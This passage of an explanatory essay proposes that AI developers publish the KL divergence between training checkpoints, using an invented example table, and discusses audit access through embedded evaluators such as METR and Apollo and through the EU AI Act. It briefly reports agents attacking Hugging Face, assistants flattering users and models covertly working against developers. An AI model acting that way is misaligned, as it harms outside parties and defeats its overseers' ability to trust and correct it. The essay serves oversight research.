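A developer could compute the KL divergence itself instead of using any of these substitutes, because it has its assistant's logprobs and whatever checkpoints it saved during training. It could then publish the result without releasing the weights, the training data or the logprobs of individual answers.

### A reporting protocol

The report could be a short table with a few notes. To produce it, the developer would:

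1. Name the checkpoints it will compare, and state what kind of training came between them.
2. Agree on a set of prompts with an outside party, after training has ended, so that it can't train on them.
3. Have the released assistant answer each prompt several times, at a temperature of 1 and without cutting off improbable tokens.
4. Have every checkpoint score those same answers, including any hidden reasoning, with the same system prompt.
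5. Report the average logprob of an answer under each checkpoint, the average length, the number of prompts and answers, and the standard error of the differences.

The names matter because the reference model can change partway through a project. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used a supervised model, Alpaca-7B, as the reference for its first round of reinforcement learning, and the model from that round as the reference for the second.

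The figures below are invented, for answers that average 400 tokens.

| Checkpoint | Average logprob of an answer (nats) | Gain over the previous checkpoint | Gain per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −265 | | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −236 | 29 | 0.073 |
| After first round of reinforcement learning | −241 | −5 | −0.013 |
| Released assistant | −225 | 16 | 0.040 |

Because the released assistant wrote the answers, subtracting any earlier row from the last one gives the assistant's KL divergence from that row's model. The divergence is 40 nats from the base model, 11 from the fine-tuned model and 16 from the checkpoint before the last round. The gains add up to the total because they are all measured on the same answers. The gain of −5 means the first round of reinforcement learning made the final assistant's answers less probable on average, so the second round must have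 reversed some of the first round's effects.

Only the gain in the last row equals the KL divergence of its own stage. To get the divergence of an earlier stage, the developer would have to sample new answers from the checkpoint at the end of that stage. In the earlier example, where the probability of A went from 0.5 to 0.9 and then down to 0.6, the gains of −0.291 and 0.311 sum to exactly the true total of 0.020 nats, while the divergences of the two stages sum to far more.

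The developer could also split each figure between the hidden reasoning and the visible answer without revealing the reasoning, since the two log ratios add up to the log ratio for the whole text. For an agent, the report would need to state whether a figure covers one step or a whole task. Kwa and colleagues, for example, define the divergence as an average over the situations a policy reaches, so a divergence of 0.04 nats per step would be 2 nats over a 50-step task.

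The standard error depends on whether the prompts are the only ones of interest or a sample from a larger population. Suppose the developer samples 10 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The log ratios have a standard deviation of 4 nats among answers to the same prompt, and the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 3 nats. If readers care only about those 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 4/√10,000, or 0.04 nats. If the prompts are a random sample of what users ask, it is √(3²/1,000 + 4²/10,000), or 0.10 nats. Extra answers to the same prompts would barely reduce the second figure.

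Neither figure accounts for randomness in training. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), researchers trained policies with a range of penalty strengths, then measured reward and KL from the supervised model on held-out prompts. Reward did not rise steadily with KL, which the researchers took as a sign of significant noise in training. A developer who repeated the same training recipe might therefore get a noticeably different KL, even if each measurement had a tiny standard error.

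Outsiders would have to trust the developer's arithmetic unless someone checked it. An evaluator inside the company could do this by rescoring a random sample of the answers. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint when it saves the file. A hash is a short string computed from the file that changes if the file does, so the evaluator could later confirm that the developer hadn't substituted a reference that gave a more favourable result.

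A developer's report of the KL divergence would supply the missing logprobs and reference policy, and remove the problems with stand-in models and mismatched tokenisers. But a divergence of 11 nats at one company would still not represent the same amount of optimisation as 11 nats at another, and readers would still not know how the reward goes wrong. An evaluator who could run the checkpoints might learn more by asking people to compare the checkpoints' answers.

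### Figures that closed developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published KL figures for research models. OpenAI reported 18 and 14 nats for its 2020 summarisers. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* plots a preference model's score against √KL. Because the lines were nearly straight, the researchers concluded that most of their training had changed the policy only a little. They also guessed that the lines might show the maximum reward available at a given KL.

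The preference model's score is a proxy reward, so a straight line doesn't show that people kept preferring the later answers. Anthropic's paper also mentions an analysis of rejection sampling that assigns a KL of log(N/k) to the best k of N answers. For the best of 16, that is 2.8 nats, while the usual formula gives 1.8. A published curve therefore needs a note on how the researchers calculated the values on its horizontal axis.

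In November 2026, OpenAI published a different average of logprobs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the average negative logprob per token. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of company code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76 (lower is better).

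Subtracting two of these scores doesn't give a KL divergence. The 0.15 difference between GPT-4 and the recent model is an average log ratio over a fixed set of code, whereas a KL divergence would average over answers sampled from the newer model. The scores also describe base models, before any training as assistants. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz objects that perplexity therefore misses at least half of the picture. He points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from training after the base model. The protocol's stage-by-stage KL figures would describe that training.

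Mowshowitz also objects that scores from different developers depend on their tokenisers and data. According to Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos*, Pachocki concedes that laboratories may use different metrics and that perplexity leaves out what models gain from reasoning before they answer. KL between two checkpoints of one model avoids the tokeniser problem if both split text in the same way.

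Pachocki acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. The disclosure suggests that developers can publish average logprobs when they see a strong enough reason. It is weaker evidence that they would publish KL, because a table of KL by training stage would reveal more about a training recipe than one perplexity score per model does.

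### How much access an audit needs

Evaluators with black-box access can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need white-box access (to the model's internal workings) and information about how the developer trained and deployed it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators have often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also notes that a misaligned model can do harm inside a company before its release.

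KL can't be measured from the final checkpoint alone, but measuring it takes much less than full white-box access. An evaluator needs only an interface that accepts a text and returns its logprob under a chosen checkpoint.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access, which it regards as the minimum for an informative audit, and treats access to logprobs as a separate, stronger form. According to the paper, black-box access provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and produces results that faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, so its position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues. Reading a large sample of answers is a more direct way to find out how often an assistant flatters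 its users than measuring KL, but the answers alone won't show how far training moved the assistant.

Developers object mainly because they want to keep some information secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't share all safety-relevant information with the public because some would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers also worry that others will imitate their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports measures against unauthorised distillation of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

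The worry about imitation is a good reason to withhold the logprobs of individual tokens, but it hardly applies to the protocol, because a rival can't train a model on an average over 10,000 answers. Secrecy is a more serious objection, since the table would reveal how many stages a developer used and roughly how much each one changed the model. Replacing the descriptions with neutral labels would protect the training recipe, but readers would no longer know how much of the divergence came from training on imitation and how much from training on a reward. The developer could compromise by showing an evaluator the full table and publishing only the divergence of the released assistant from the fine-tuned model.

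Publishing the figure could also make it less informative. If regulators or customers treated a low KL as a sign of safety, developers could lower it by distilling an optimised model into a fresh copy of the original, or by choosing a reference policy from later in training. An evaluator would need to know the training history to notice either.

### Who could obtain the figures

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Their tasks include checking that the company follows its safety practices and helping to assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. The commitment does not mention checkpoints, logprobs or divergence, although work on training pipelines could easily involve all three. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would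 adopt the same approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic's arrangement began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* attributes the restriction on architecture to a fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. That restriction needn't prevent a KL measurement, because an evaluator can compare logprobs without knowing the model's architecture.

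Publishing the result may be harder than obtaining it. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might speed up other developers' work. A stage-by-stage KL table might well count as such a detail. METR could then report that it had seen the figures and whether they affected its conclusions, but the public would not see them.

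On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The terms he quotes cover training data and "model checkpoints", the most explicit reference to one of the missing inputs. To measure KL divergence, an assessor would still need permission to run the checkpoints for the reference policy and the trained model on the same text.

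Evaluators may also have more urgent things to measure. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify and report on publicly. A claim such as "the released assistant is within 12 nats of the fine-tuned checkpoint on these prompts" would suit this format well, but it would provide little evidence about whether a model is covertly working against its developer, which is the proposal's concern.

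These arrangements are voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators one of five principles of AI legislation.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The documentation must describe the training process, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. The two articles and the list of required documentation don't mention checkpoints, logprobs or divergence. The Commission could probably still request a KL measurement if it could show that it needed one to assess compliance, but the Act's confidentiality rules cover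 trade secrets, so the public might never see the result.
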